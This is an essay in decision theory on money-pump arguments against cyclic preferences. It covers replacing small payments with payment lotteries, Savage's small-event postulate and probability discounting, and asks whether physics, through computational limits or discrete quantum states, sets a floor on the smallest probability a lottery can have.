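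The method needs three events with positive probability, but the probabilities need not be small. Mongin (2012) replies to Gustafsson in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the exploiter cannot stipulate these probabilities. The argument depends on the agent's own beliefs, and the agent may not trust the exploiter's description of the device. If the agent is certain that the die will not show 1 or 2, it has no reason to prefer G1 to G2, and its preferences no longer form a strict cycle.

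This protects only some agents. If the agent also prefers B to C, each gamble has a better outcome than the next in two of the three events, so the cycle remains even if the agent rules out one event. An agent that distrusts one die may also trust another, or may be unsure about tomorrow's weather. Because Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which the agent pays, the agent avoids the argument only if it could never consider three mutually exclusive events possible.

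Mongin thinks a deeper problem is that the agent's preferences may depend on the event itself. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for a climb next year. If the climber is in excellent shape, all three will be equally dull, and if in mediocre shape, all three will be equally horrendous. The climber will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if in fair shape, and even then will be indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa. If the three gambles depend on the climber's shape, only one event involves a strict preference, so only one of the three comparisons between gambles is strict and there is no cycle.

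The obvious remedy is a roulette wheel with three colours. Mongin rejects it because the climber would still be uncertain about their shape, so each colour would cover cases in which their preferences differ. This reason seems insufficient. Three colours and three levels of fitness give nine combinations. When the gambles depend on colour, each is better than the next in one of the combinations where the climber is in fair shape, and they are equally good in the other eight. The dominance principle therefore still produces a cycle, provided the climber thinks they could be in fair shape whichever colour comes up. If the climber's preferences reversed in excellent or mediocre shape, the exploiter could make every gamble give the same climb in those cases.

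A die or a roulette wheel can therefore remove the need for a bonus, but it cannot widen the agent's margins. If the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, its margin for one gamble over another is never wider than its widest margin for one item over another. If it would not pay a cent to swap any item for another, it would not pay a guaranteed cent to swap any gamble for another.

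## Replacing a small payment with a small chance of a larger one

An agent that would not pay a whole cent for any swap may still accept a small chance of having to pay one. Gustafsson suggests using such chances if an agent cares only about discrete things. He needs an assumption he calls Stochastic Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a certain kind of lottery to Y. The lottery gives X with some probability p, which can be 0 but not 1, and otherwise gives some souring X− of X.

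Gustafsson uses p for the chance of not paying. The chance of paying is q = 1 − p, which can be as large as 1 or arbitrarily small, but not zero.

This stochastic premise is weaker than the payment premise. An agent that would pay with certainty satisfies it with q = 1, but some agents satisfy only the stochastic premise. For example, someone who cares only about the expected number of coins they have does not prefer having five coins and paying one to having four. But they do prefer having five coins with a 1/200 chance of losing one to having four, because the expected number is then 4.995.

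The lottery also has to be worse than X for the pump to work, because otherwise the agent would lose nothing by accepting it. This follows from a dominance principle that Gustafsson uses elsewhere in his book, according to which replacing one possible result of a lottery with a less preferred souring of it makes the lottery worse. He thinks even people who dislike risk should accept this principle, and he notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends some violations of expected utility theory, accepts a stronger one.

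### A one-in-200 chance of paying a cent

Suppose the smallest possible payment is one cent, and the agent's strongest preference, for A over B, is worth 0.01 cents to it. Suppose also that, for the agent, a chance q of paying a cent is as bad as paying q cents for certain. It will then accept any chance below 1/100 of paying a cent to swap B for A. The exploiter can choose a chance of 1/200, which costs the agent 0.005 cents on average.

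Let A, B and C be drinks. Every morning the agent starts with A and the exploiter runs the Upfront Money Pump, but to keep A the agent must now accept a 1/200 chance of paying a cent. As before, the agent foresees that it would take B if it refused this lottery, so it accepts and keeps A. On average, the first payment comes on the 200th morning.

| Mornings | Chance of at least one payment | Average total paid |
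|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 cents |
| 200 | 63.3% | 1 cent |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 cents |
| 2,000 | 99.996% | 10 cents |

The chance of at least one payment after n mornings is 1 − (199/200)ⁿ, which approaches 100% but never reaches it. Knowing about all 1,000 mornings in advance doesn't help the agent. It gets a new drink each morning, so nothing it does today changes tomorrow's offer, and a few cents don't change which drink it prefers.

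In general, if the smallest payment is u and the widest margin is m, the agent's chance of paying must be below m/u. The same ratio determined the size of the bundles in the previous section, which had to contain more than u/m copies. With a margin of 0.01 cents, the exploiter can ask for a guaranteed cent on 101 cups or a 1/101 chance of a cent on one cup. Unlike the bundle, the lottery doesn't require the agent's margins for single cups to add up.

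A larger payment requires a smaller chance. If the exploiter wants a dollar instead of a cent, the chance has to be below 1 in 10,000, and for $1,000 it has to be below 1 in 10 million. An exploiter who has trouble producing very small chances should therefore ask for the smallest payment available.

Replacing the payment with a chance of a larger one can work even if the agent doesn't weigh chances in proportion to their size. Suppose the agent dislikes gambling and treats every small chance of paying as five times larger than it is. A 1/200 chance of paying a cent then feels like a loss of 0.025 cents, which exceeds its margin, so it refuses. But a 1/1,000 chance feels like a loss of only 0.005 cents. The exploiter needs only one chance that the agent minds less than its margin. If the agent minds every chance of paying, however small, by more than its margin, this method fails and the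 case needs separate treatment.

Gustafsson says he could adjust his other assumptions about sourings in the same way. This makes it easier to pump an agent with the preferences A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. With payments in whole cents, the agent had to prefer A minus three cents to B. The exploiter can instead combine C with a 1/1,000 chance of paying a cent and A with a 2/1,000 chance, then raise the chance for A to 3/1,000 in the pump itself. The agent then has to give up only 0.003 cents on average. But this works only if a 1/1,000 difference in the chance of paying a cent is enough to break the agent's indifference between C and A.

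### Exploitation that may never happen

On most mornings the agent pays nothing and ends up with what it would have had if it had refused every offer. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the exploitation "only probabilistic", but adds that the exploiter still risks nothing.

The payment lottery differs from ordinary gambling because it has no prizes. A casino makes money on average but sometimes has to pay a winner, and the gambler accepts a likely loss in exchange for a chance of winning. The agent in the pump can only end up a cent worse off or no better off than if it had kept A for free.

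The objection is that the agent knowingly took a chance of a loss, with no chance of a gain, when it could have had the same item without that chance. The possibility of losing is not enough to make a choice irrational, since anyone who makes a sensible bet might lose too. If it is irrational to pay an exploiter for something one could have kept for free, it seems just as irrational to accept a chance of paying on these terms, although the expected loss is smaller. An agent that is lucky for 1,000 mornings has made the same choices as one that pays, and Gustafsson assumes that rationality does not depend on luck.

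One of the pumps in Gustafsson's argument for Continuity, the Lexi-Optimist Pump, involves a different kind of uncertainty. The payment is certain, but the exploiter might have to provide a marvellous outcome. The pump works against someone who prefers any chance of that outcome, however small, to a modest improvement in what they have. An exploiter can charge them the same fixed amount for a one-in-a-billion chance as for a one-in-a-million chance.

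Gustafsson therefore calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument. It needs an extra principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything, and he admits that this principle may be less plausible than the one against paying for nothing. An exploiter who uses a payment lottery is less likely to be paid on any given occasion but never has to give anything in return, so the argument against cyclic preferences can use payment lotteries without that principle.

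### Why the premise is hard to derive

Gustafsson introduces the stochastic premise in a footnote as a fallback and gives no separate argument for it there. For an agent that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, one can derive it. Besides Continuity and Transitivity, the derivation uses two axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
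- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of X to one with the same chance of Y, provided that the rest of the two lotteries is the same.

Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and let X− be X minus a cent. By Completeness, there are three cases:

1. **The agent prefers X− to Y.** It would then make the payment for certain, so q = 1 works.
2. **The agent is indifferent between X− and Y.** By Independence, a lottery between X and X− is better than X− alone. By Transitivity, it is then better than Y too, so any q between 0 and 1 works.
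3. **The agent prefers Y to X−.** Then X ≻ Y ≻ X−, and by Continuity some lottery between X and X− is better than Y.

But we can't use this derivation in an argument against cyclic preferences, because its second case assumes Transitivity, which every agent with cyclic preferences violates. The derivation shows at most that such an agent would accept a payment lottery if its preferences were transitive, not that it will accept one with the cyclic preferences it has.

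The arguer can avoid the second case by choosing a payment so large, say $1,000, that the agent clearly prefers Y to X−. The derivation then needs only Continuity. But the arguer still has to explain why violating Continuity is irrational, and Gustafsson can do this only at the end of his series of arguments. His argument for Transitivity relies on Completeness, his argument for Independence relies on both, and his argument for Continuity relies on all three and the payment premise.

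Suppose someone prefers X to Y, but prefers Y to having X with even the smallest chance of losing $1,000. They also prefer Y to X with a certain loss of $1,000, so they violate Continuity. Gustafsson uses the payment premise to find a fixed amount they would pay to have X rather than Y. By Transitivity, they would also pay this amount to have X without risk rather than X with a tiny chance of losing $1,000. An exploiter could then charge them as much to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of the loss as to remove a one-in-a-million chance, which Gustafsson considers irrational.

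But anyone who accepts the payment premise can get the stochastic premise by setting q = 1, so they need no lottery. The arguer turned to lotteries because some agents might refuse to make any payment with certainty. Defending the lotteries through Gustafsson's case for Continuity assumes either that these agents would make such a payment or that they would be irrational not to.

The stochastic premise therefore has to be plausible in its own right. It is easier to accept than Continuity, which covers every bad outcome, including death. Many people think it reasonable to refuse any added risk of death for a second candy bar. With the stochastic premise, the arguer can choose what the agent stands to lose, such as a cent. Someone who says they prefer tea to coffee, but would order coffee to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of paying a cent, does not seem to have much of a preference for tea.

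This will not persuade someone who thinks some preferences serve only as tie-breakers. A person who prefers a blue cup to a green one only as a tie-breaker would take the green cup to avoid any chance of paying, so lotteries work no better against them than small payments did.

### Savage's small events

The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in one of the best-known theories of rational choice. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. His postulate P6 says that if the agent prefers act f to act g, then for any consequence x, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each small enough that the agent would still prefer f to g if x replaced the usual result of either act in that event.

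Let f be having A, g be having B, and x be having A minus a cent. P6 then implies that there is an event of positive probability, perhaps a particular run of coin tosses, such that the agent would still prefer A to B if A came with a payment lottery, in which she pays a cent only if that event happens.

P6 is more demanding than the stochastic premise. Because x can be any consequence, including death, an agent violates P6 if they refuse every added risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. P6 also requires the small events to be among those the agent is already considering, whereas Gustafsson requires only that a suitable lottery is possible.

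The corresponding condition on probabilities is P6′, which Gaifman and Liu (2018) explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. It requires that whenever an event E is more probable than an event F, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so small that E is still more probable than F combined with that event.

An agent who considers only one roll of a fair die violates P6′. Let E be rolling a one, and let F be an impossible event. P6′ then requires dividing the states into events less probable than 1/6, but every event with positive probability includes at least one face, so none is less probable than 1/6. Adding a coin toss produces events with probability 1/12, but P6′ then requires even less probable ones, and the same problem remains after any finite number of tosses. An agent who satisfies P6′ must therefore consider infinitely many events, including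 some with arbitrarily small positive probabilities.

Gaifman and Liu show that P6′ is equivalent to two simpler conditions taken together:

- **Fineness:** for any event with positive probability, one can divide the states into finitely many events that are each less probable than it.
- **Tightness:** if E is more probable than F, one can add some event of positive probability to F and make it more probable, but still less probable than E.

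An exploiter needs something like both tightness and fineness. Tightness resembles the assumption that the agent has a margin, since it means that a strict difference always leaves some room. Fineness guarantees a supply of low-probability events. An agent could have a margin for every preference without there being enough low-probability events, and vice versa.

In his proof, Savage uses P6′ to divide an event into two parts of roughly equal probability and a small leftover, then repeatedly moves some of the leftover into the two parts. Each step at least halves the leftover's probability. By the twentieth division, that probability is at most 1 in 524,288, which is small enough for a one-cent payment lottery even if the agent's margin is only 1/500,000 of a cent.

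### Is it irrational to lack small events?

Savage gives a reason to doubt that rationality requires this supply of events. Discussing a different assumption, about the probabilities of infinite collections of events, he writes that no assumption belongs among his postulates "unless we actually feel that its violation deserves to be called inconsistent or unreasonable". It is hard to call someone inconsistent or unreasonable for thinking that the world has only finitely many possible states, because even though they may be wrong about the world, their preferences don't conflict with each other.

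Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, criticises standard theories of subjective probability for using structural axioms, which he does not regard as axioms of pure rationality. Fineness looks like a structural axiom, because whether an agent satisfies it depends on which events there are. Tightness is harder to classify, since it partly concerns how the agent compares those events.

Assuming that every agent has a random device, such as a coin it can toss forever, would guarantee enough events. *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability* rejects this assumption as a "deus ex machina". Savage wanted a theory of rational choice that also covers situations where it is unnatural to think about random devices, and adding one to every situation defeats this purpose.

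Gaifman and Liu are more sympathetic to P6′. They call it a technical condition, but they agree with Savage that it is more intuitive than an earlier axiom by the mathematicians Bruno de Finetti and Bernard Koopman, which requires divisions of the states into arbitrarily large numbers of equally probable events. Their criticism is mostly of two other assumptions. They prove that Savage could have used a much smaller collection of events, which is still infinite but can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One builds it by starting with a few states and splitting them repeatedly, as if to account for features of the world that the original description left out.

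In the example with the three drinks, any chance below 1/100 is enough for the exploiter. Some of these smaller models have no event with a probability of exactly 1/200, or of exactly 1/n for any whole number n above 1, but the available probabilities come arbitrarily close to any number between 0 and 1, so some of them are below 1/100.

The criticism of random devices also weakens money-pump arguments less than it weakens Savage's theory. Savage needs small events in every situation to which his theory applies, while Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the agent would pay, and he may describe one that contains a roulette wheel. He also doesn't need events of every small probability. If the smallest available chance were one in a million, a one-cent payment lottery would still work on every agent that values a chance in proportion to its probability and has a margin above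 a millionth of a cent.

However, there may be a limit to what the arguer can describe. Gaifman and Liu accept ordinary hypothetical examples, but they object to making an agent weigh physical impossibilities, such as a good six-egg omelette made from five good eggs and a rotten one, as seriously as everyday outcomes. They direct this objection at Savage's assumption that any consequence could occur in any state, and they don't apply it to small probabilities. But someone could extend it to a lottery with a chance so small that no physical process could produce it.

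### Agents who ignore small chances

Other agents can consider very small chances but choose to ignore them. Under Nicolausian discounting, named after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, an agent ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The policy is meant to avoid fanaticism, which is roughly the willingness to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of something valuable enough.

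Suppose the agent ignores every chance below 1 in 10,000 and otherwise values chances in proportion to their size. If its margin is 0.01 cents, the exploiter can still use the 1 in 200 chance of paying a cent, because the agent takes that chance into account and accepts it.

Now suppose the agent's margin is only 0.00001 cents. If a chance of paying a cent is large enough for the agent to take into account, it costs the agent at least 0.0001 cents on average, so the agent refuses. It would accept a 1/20,000 chance, but only because it treats that chance as zero. It therefore considers A with this payment lottery exactly as good as A, and the exploiter can't say that it has chosen something it considers worse. In general, the exploiter needs a chance at least as large as the threshold but smaller than m/u, and no such chance exists if the margin is too narrow.

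The agent satisfies the stochastic premise, because it prefers having A with a 1/20,000 chance of paying to having B. But it violates the dominance principle, because it does not prefer A alone to A with the lottery. Someone could call the agent irrational for that reason, but they would then be relying on dominance rather than on a loss that the agent recognises.

Repetition makes the policy harder to apply. If every morning the agent accepts a 1 in 20,000 chance of paying, its chance of paying at least once in two mornings is just under 1 in 10,000, which it can still ignore. Over three mornings the chance is about 1.5 in 10,000, which it has to take into account. Whether the agent can ignore the chance of paying therefore depends on how many mornings it considers together.

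Someone who ignores small chances therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that every such procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of orthodox decision theory or to cyclic preferences.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) is about the exploitation of such agents. Even without cyclic preferences, ignoring small chances can lead an agent to violate Independence, and the exploiter can then demand an ordinary payment for certain. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $10 if two coin tosses both land heads. The exploiter tells it about two offers in advance:

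1. The agent may pay $1 now, in which case the exploiter makes no further offer.
2. If it refuses and both tosses land heads, it may swap the $10 for a 1/5,000 chance of winning $1 million.

At the second offer, the chance of winning is above the threshold and worth $200 on average, so the agent would swap, and it foresees this at the first offer. The probability of two heads is 1/4, so refusing to pay leads to a 1/20,000 chance of winning $1 million, which the agent ignores and therefore values at nothing. If it pays, it has a 1/4 chance of $10, which is worth $1.50 on average after subtracting the $1 payment. It therefore pays $1 to keep a ticket that it could have kept for free by refusing both offers.

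The agent could protect itself by always using the probabilities it had before the first toss. After two heads, it would still ignore the chance of winning $1 million and keep the $10, so it would have no reason to pay the dollar. But it would be turning down a 1/5,000 chance that it would gladly have taken if nobody had tossed the coins first.

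## Producing events of very small probability

The argument so far has assumed that the exploiter can offer a lottery with any probability they name, such as 1 in 200. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that a lottery needs a physical process that produces an event with the right probability. If the probability is one divided by Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out, the exploiter would have to flip an absurd number of coins. The agent could instead agree to pay if a lump of solid gold appears out of thin air, but some positive numbers are smaller than even that probability. The poster reluctantly sides with ultrafinitists, who deny that extremely large numbers are meaningful, and concludes that extremely small and extremely large numbers have no physical meaning.

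A commenter answered that a cheap lottery ticket gives a low enough chance for practical purposes. One party would buy a ticket, and the agent would pay $1 if it won. Someone replied that this chance is "a measly one in a billion" and that only the agent can decide whether it is low enough.

The reply is right that the agent decides whether the probability is small enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of paying $1 costs 10⁻⁷ cents on average, so an agent with a margin of 10⁻⁸ cents would refuse it. But the exploiter can then pick numbers in two separate lotteries and collect only if both sets win. The chance is now one in 10¹⁸, the average cost is 10⁻¹⁶ cents, and the agent accepts. The two of them can write down the numbers and check them against the published draws without buying tickets, which would cost more than the exploiter could hope to collect and might win a jackpot.

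The objection succeeds only if the agent's margin is too narrow for any lottery that anyone could run. That depends on whether there is a probability floor, a smallest positive probability that an offered lottery can have.

### Counting the coin flips

A fair coin lands heads n times in a row with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra flip halves this probability, so even a fairly short run of heads is extremely improbable.

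| Chance the exploiter wants | Heads in a row | Time at one flip a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 60 | 1 minute |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 333 | About 5½ minutes |

Most of these runs are slightly less likely than the chance in the first column. This suits the exploiter, who needs only a chance below m/u, where m is the agent's margin and u is the payment. With a margin of 0.01 cents and a payment of one cent, seven heads in a row are enough. If the smallest payment were a dollar, the exploiter would need 14.

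Graham's number comes from the mathematician Ronald Graham's work on a problem about colouring the lines between the corners of many-dimensional cubes, where it served as an upper limit on the answer. It is the last in a sequence of 64 numbers, each vastly larger than the one before. Even the first is larger than a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than 7 trillion 3s in it.

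The exploiter needs only as many coin flips as the base-2 logarithm of Graham's number, but that number is an exponential tower of 3s, and taking the logarithm removes only about one 3 from the tower. Even a tower of five 3s would require a number of flips with about 3.6 trillion digits. Nobody could physically make all the flips needed for Graham's number.

However, the exploiter rarely has to make them all, because the lottery can stop at the first tail. The exploiter always makes the first flip, makes the second only if the first lands heads, makes the third only if both land heads, and so on. The average number of flips is therefore

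1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ,

which is less than two however large n is. Even if the agreed chance is one over Graham's number, half of all such lotteries end after one flip, and only about one in 10¹⁸ lasts longer than a minute at one flip a second.

The lottery is therefore easy to run, but nobody could complete the run of heads that makes the agent pay. Suppose the coins, the time or the energy would run out after M flips, before that run is complete. If all M flips land heads, the lottery stops without a result and the agent owes nothing. The agent's chance of paying is therefore zero, so A with this lottery is not a souring of A, and an agent that knows this gives up nothing by accepting it.

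If the exploiter changes the terms so that the agent also pays when the lottery breaks off, the chance of paying is 2⁻ᴹ, which is much higher than one over Graham's number. M flips of a fair coin cannot produce a positive chance below 2⁻ᴹ under any terms.

### When the device makes mistakes

The exploiter has to worry about errors long before running out of coins. A slight bias in the coin is the least serious of these, because extra flips can make up for it. If heads comes up 51% of the time, 333 heads in a row are more than 700 times as likely as with a fair coin, but requiring nine more heads brings the probability back below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

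More flips don't help if the device charges the agent by mistake. Let q be the intended chance of paying, a the probability that the device misses a payment that is due, and b the probability that it takes a payment that isn't due. The real chance of paying is then

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b.

Suppose the exploiter wants the agent to pay with a chance q of one in a billion, but the device misses 1% of the payments that are due and takes a payment that isn't due with a chance b of one in a million. Due payments then add 0.99 in a billion to the agent's real chance of paying, and wrongful ones add almost exactly one in a million, so the real chance is about a thousand times what the exploiter intended. An agent with a margin of 10⁻⁸ cents would accept a one-cent lottery with the intended chance but refuse this one. When q is far smaller than b, the real chance is roughly b, so even lowering q to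 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would leave it at about one in a million.

Missed payments matter much less. They only lower the agent's chance of paying, and some chance remains unless the device misses every payment that is due.

The exploiter can reduce wrongful payments by using three devices and collecting only if all three agree. If each wrongly signals a payment one time in a million, and their errors are independent, all three do so together one time in 10¹⁸. But some errors affect every device at once, for example if the exploiter has misunderstood the agreement or is cheating. If the chance of such a shared error is one in 10¹², adding devices cannot reduce the chance of a wrongful payment below that. Similarly, after 333 heads in a row, it would be much more reasonable to suspect the coin or whoever was counting than to believe that a fair coin had landed that way.

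This makes it look as if every real device has a probability floor set by its mistakes. But the agent is comparing two options, and the same mistake can occur in both. Suppose the exploiter's machine has access to the agent's purse throughout the trading, and may wrongly take a cent whether or not the agent accepts the lottery. If the agent refuses, its chance of losing a cent is b. If it accepts, the chance is given by the formula above. Accepting therefore adds

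q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b − b = q(1 − a − b)

to the chance of losing a cent. With the same figures as before, the increase is 0.99 in a billion, although the device makes mistakes a thousand times more often than that. If the agent weighs chances in proportion to their size, the pump works as intended. The agent accepts an extra chance of paying that it could have avoided while keeping A.

The exploiter can therefore produce a difference between two chances that is much smaller than either chance. This works only if the two error rates are almost equal. If the machine took a cent by mistake 1.01 times in a million when the agent accepted and once in a million when it refused, the mistakes would add a chance of ten in a billion, ten times what the exploiter wanted to add.

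### Limits on resources and control

Physics limits the number of possible flips. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, such as changing a 0 to a 1, since the Big Bang. The estimate uses the Margolus–Levitin theorem from quantum mechanics, by which a system's maximum number of operations per second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter close enough for any information from it to have reached us, and multiplied by the age of the universe.

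If every one of those operations had been a coin flip, the longest possible run of heads would have had a probability of 2 to the power of −10¹²⁰, a decimal with about 3 × 10¹¹⁹ zeros after the point. Memory would not be the obstacle, because an exploiter who only tallies heads needs 399 bits to count to 10¹²⁰, and Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe can register about 10⁹⁰ bits.

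Human technology is far more limited, but that limit doesn't protect most agents from exploitation. Around 2001, Lloyd gave a deliberately high estimate of 10³¹ operations in two years for all the computers in the world. If each operation had been a coin flip, the exploiter could have offered a chance of 2^(−10³¹), ignoring device errors. Exploiting an ordinary preference for one drink over another wouldn't require a chance anywhere near that small.

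The Margolus–Levitin theorem is well established, but Lloyd's total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The part that includes gravity is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. The total also grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times older could have performed a hundred times as many operations.

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* proposes that if the universe is a computer, limits on information processing should count as limits on physics as a whole. Even then, these limits wouldn't set a minimum probability. They restrict the number of operations, and so the number of coin flips, but they don't prevent a single event from being less probable than the longest possible run of heads. Lloyd also treats the idea that the universe is computing something as more controversial than the limits themselves.

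Standard quantum mechanics allows events of arbitrarily small probability. A qubit is a quantum system that gives one of two results when measured. An electron's spin, for example, comes out up or down. The qubit's state assigns each result a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the result's probability. If the amplitudes are cos θ for up and sin θ for down, the probability of down is sin²θ. In the standard theory, the angle θ can vary continuously, so a single measurement can give down with any probability, even one over Graham's number.

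To get a chance of 10⁻¹⁸, the experimenter still has to set the angle to 10⁻⁹ radians. If the equipment is accurate only to a millionth of a radian, the real chance could be about 10⁻¹², a million times too high. The exploiter can instead prepare two qubits and collect only if both come out down. If each has a chance of at most 10⁻¹², the chance of both is at most 10⁻²⁴, and a third qubit lowers that limit to 10⁻³⁶. Limited control over one qubit therefore doesn't set a lower limit on the probability, although a faulty detector can still trigger a payment by mistake.

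### Are quantum states discrete?

The physicists Buniy, Hsu and Zee propose in *Is Hilbert space discrete?* (2005) that the angle cannot vary continuously even in principle. (Hilbert space is the mathematical space of all possible quantum states.) They start from the idea that there may be a smallest meaningful length, roughly the Planck length of 10⁻³⁵ metres. If distances shorter than this make no difference, then turning a measuring device by a small enough angle makes no difference either, because no part of it moves that far. A finite region would then allow only finitely many different measurements and finitely many distinguishable states.

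For a device one metre long, the smallest meaningful angle would be about 10⁻³⁵ radians. An amplitude of that size corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰, slightly less than the probability of a fair coin landing heads 232 times in a row.

This argument shows only that no experiment could rule out discrete states if the steps between them are small enough, not that states are discrete. Buniy and colleagues also allow that the steps in the size of an amplitude could be much finer than this. To describe the faint outer edge of a particle's wave, the steps might have to be as small as e⁻ᴸ, where L is the size of the universe in Planck lengths, or about 10⁶¹. The corresponding probability would be that of tossing about 3 × 10⁶¹ heads in a row.

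*Does Probability become Fuzzy in Small Regions of Spacetime?* (2007) extends the argument beyond quantum theory. In one of its examples, an astronaut tries to find the exact probability that a loaded coin lands heads. If a small region of space limits the astronaut's precision, no test there could distinguish a sufficiently small chance from zero. But people usually calculate the one-in-a-billion chance of 30 heads in a row from the chance of heads on one flip, which isn't small, rather than by repeating the experiment billions of times.

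*Discrete Hilbert Space, the Born Rule, and Quantum Gravity* (Hsu 2020) comes closer to proposing a probability floor. Hsu suggests that parts of a quantum state may not exist if their norm, or size, is below some threshold. For the visible universe, he puts the threshold below 10⁻⁶¹. Since a probability is the square of a norm, the floor would be below 10⁻¹²², roughly the chance of 405 heads in a row. He expects such a small threshold to have hardly any effect on realistic laboratory experiments.

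Such a floor is harder to apply to a sequence of events than to a single measurement. Suppose someone measures 406 qubits, each equally likely to give heads or tails. Every possible sequence of results then has a norm below 10⁻⁶¹. If sequences below that threshold were impossible, no sequence could occur.

Buniy, Hsu and Zee treat sequences differently in *Discreteness and the origin of probability in quantum mechanics* (2006). They mainly discuss the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. In some branches, observers would see frequencies very different from those quantum mechanics predicts. Buniy and colleagues assume that such branches are eliminated when their combined size is small enough.

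On this approach, 406 heads in a row might be impossible, because the frequency of heads is too extreme. But the exploiter could write down a particular sequence of 203 heads and 203 tails before the measurements, and collect only if the results match it exactly. This sequence is just as improbable as 406 heads, but it belongs to the large group of sequences with ordinary frequencies, which the approach doesn't remove. Removing branches with unusual frequencies therefore doesn't set a minimum probability for every lottery.

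The most detailed recent proposal is the physicist Tim Palmer's *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025), which allows a qubit state only if the probabilities of its measurement results are fractions of the form m/L, where m and L are whole numbers. The smallest positive probability for one qubit would then be 1/L. Palmer suggests that gravity determines L, and that L is larger when it takes less gravitational energy to separate two copies of the qubit's mass.

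| Type of qubit | Palmer's estimate of L | Heads in a row to reach a chance of 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot | 10⁶⁴ to 10⁷⁰ | 213 to 233 |
| Infrared photon | 10⁹¹ | 303 |
| Trapped ion | 10¹⁰⁹ | 363 |
| Most extreme case he considers | 10²⁹⁸ | 990 |

Entangling several qubits might not give the exploiter an event of smaller probability. Palmer represents their joint state by one string of L bits for each qubit and reads the combined results from matching positions in the strings, so the frequency of any combined result is also a multiple of 1/L.

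But the exploiter could run two separate lotteries on different days. If the chance of winning each were 10⁻⁶⁴ and the usual multiplication rule for independent events held, the chance of winning both would be 10⁻¹²⁸. A minimum probability for single measurements rules this out only if the theory also limits the probabilities of series of separate events.

All of these proposals are speculative. Buniy and colleagues describe their earlier argument as speculation, though they add that perfect continuity is an equally untested assumption. Palmer's theory does make a testable prediction, which is that quantum computers will stop gaining an exponential advantage over ordinary ones on problems such as factoring large numbers once they use more than a certain number of perfect qubits. Palmer estimates this number at 200 to 400 for current types of qubit and at most 1,000 for any type, and thinks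 a test may be possible within five years. *Solving the Mysteries of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) repeats the prediction of a limit at 1,000 qubits.

A quantum computer factoring a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in encryption, which no ordinary computer can do, would count strongly against Palmer's theory. A failure would be harder to interpret, because noise and engineering problems could also explain it. For small numbers of qubits, the theory's predictions are practically the same as those of standard quantum mechanics. *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem* (2026) attributes this to the weakness of gravity, which makes the steps between states very fine.

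Physics therefore has no established probability floor, but experiments haven't shown that arbitrarily small probabilities exist either. Even the highest of Palmer's floors, 10⁻⁶⁴, would protect very few agents from money pumps. To be safe from a lottery that pays one cent with that probability, an agent would need a margin of no more than 10⁻⁶⁴ cents for every preference in its cycle. If an exploiter had run such a lottery once every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) since the Big Bang, the average total winnings would still be less than a thousandth of a cent.

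### Lotteries on existing facts

Instead of a random device, the exploiter can also use a fact that is already settled but that the agent doesn't know. Suppose a drawer contains 25 used banknotes whose serial numbers nobody has looked at. The exploiter guesses the last four digits of each note's serial number, taking the notes in order, and the agent agrees to pay a cent if every guess is right. If the agent considers all endings equally likely and the notes unrelated, its credence, or degree of belief, that it will have to pay is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

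This lottery requires no coin flips. The exploiter can stop checking the notes at the first mismatch, which is almost always on the first note. Even checking all 25 notes takes only a few minutes, so someone could complete the payment branch, unlike that of the lottery with Graham's number.

The serial numbers either match or they don't, so there may be no objective chance involved. But the agent doesn't know whether they match, and it chooses according to its beliefs. Quantum lotteries are similar in Palmer's theory, where the apparent randomness of a measurement comes from a specific but unknown relationship between the qubit and the rest of the universe.

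This method works only if the agent's credence really is that low. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the notes came from a fresh bundle, with consecutive serial numbers. If the exploiter names 25 consecutive endings, the agent's credence that they all match is about 10⁻¹⁰, because the first ending has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right and the rest then follow. The small doubt about where the notes came from raises the agent's credence in the payment by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. The exploiter would do better to name 25 endings with no pattern, but the agent may also think there is some chance that someone has looked in the drawer and seen the numbers.

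More complicated facts allow lower credences. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe can register up to 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity is included, so it has at most 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ distinguishable arrangements. An agent that spread its credence evenly over them would give each one the same probability as 10¹²⁰ heads in a row, which is still much higher than one over Graham's number. But an agent can spread its credence unevenly, so the number of arrangements doesn't limit how low its credence in any one of them can be.

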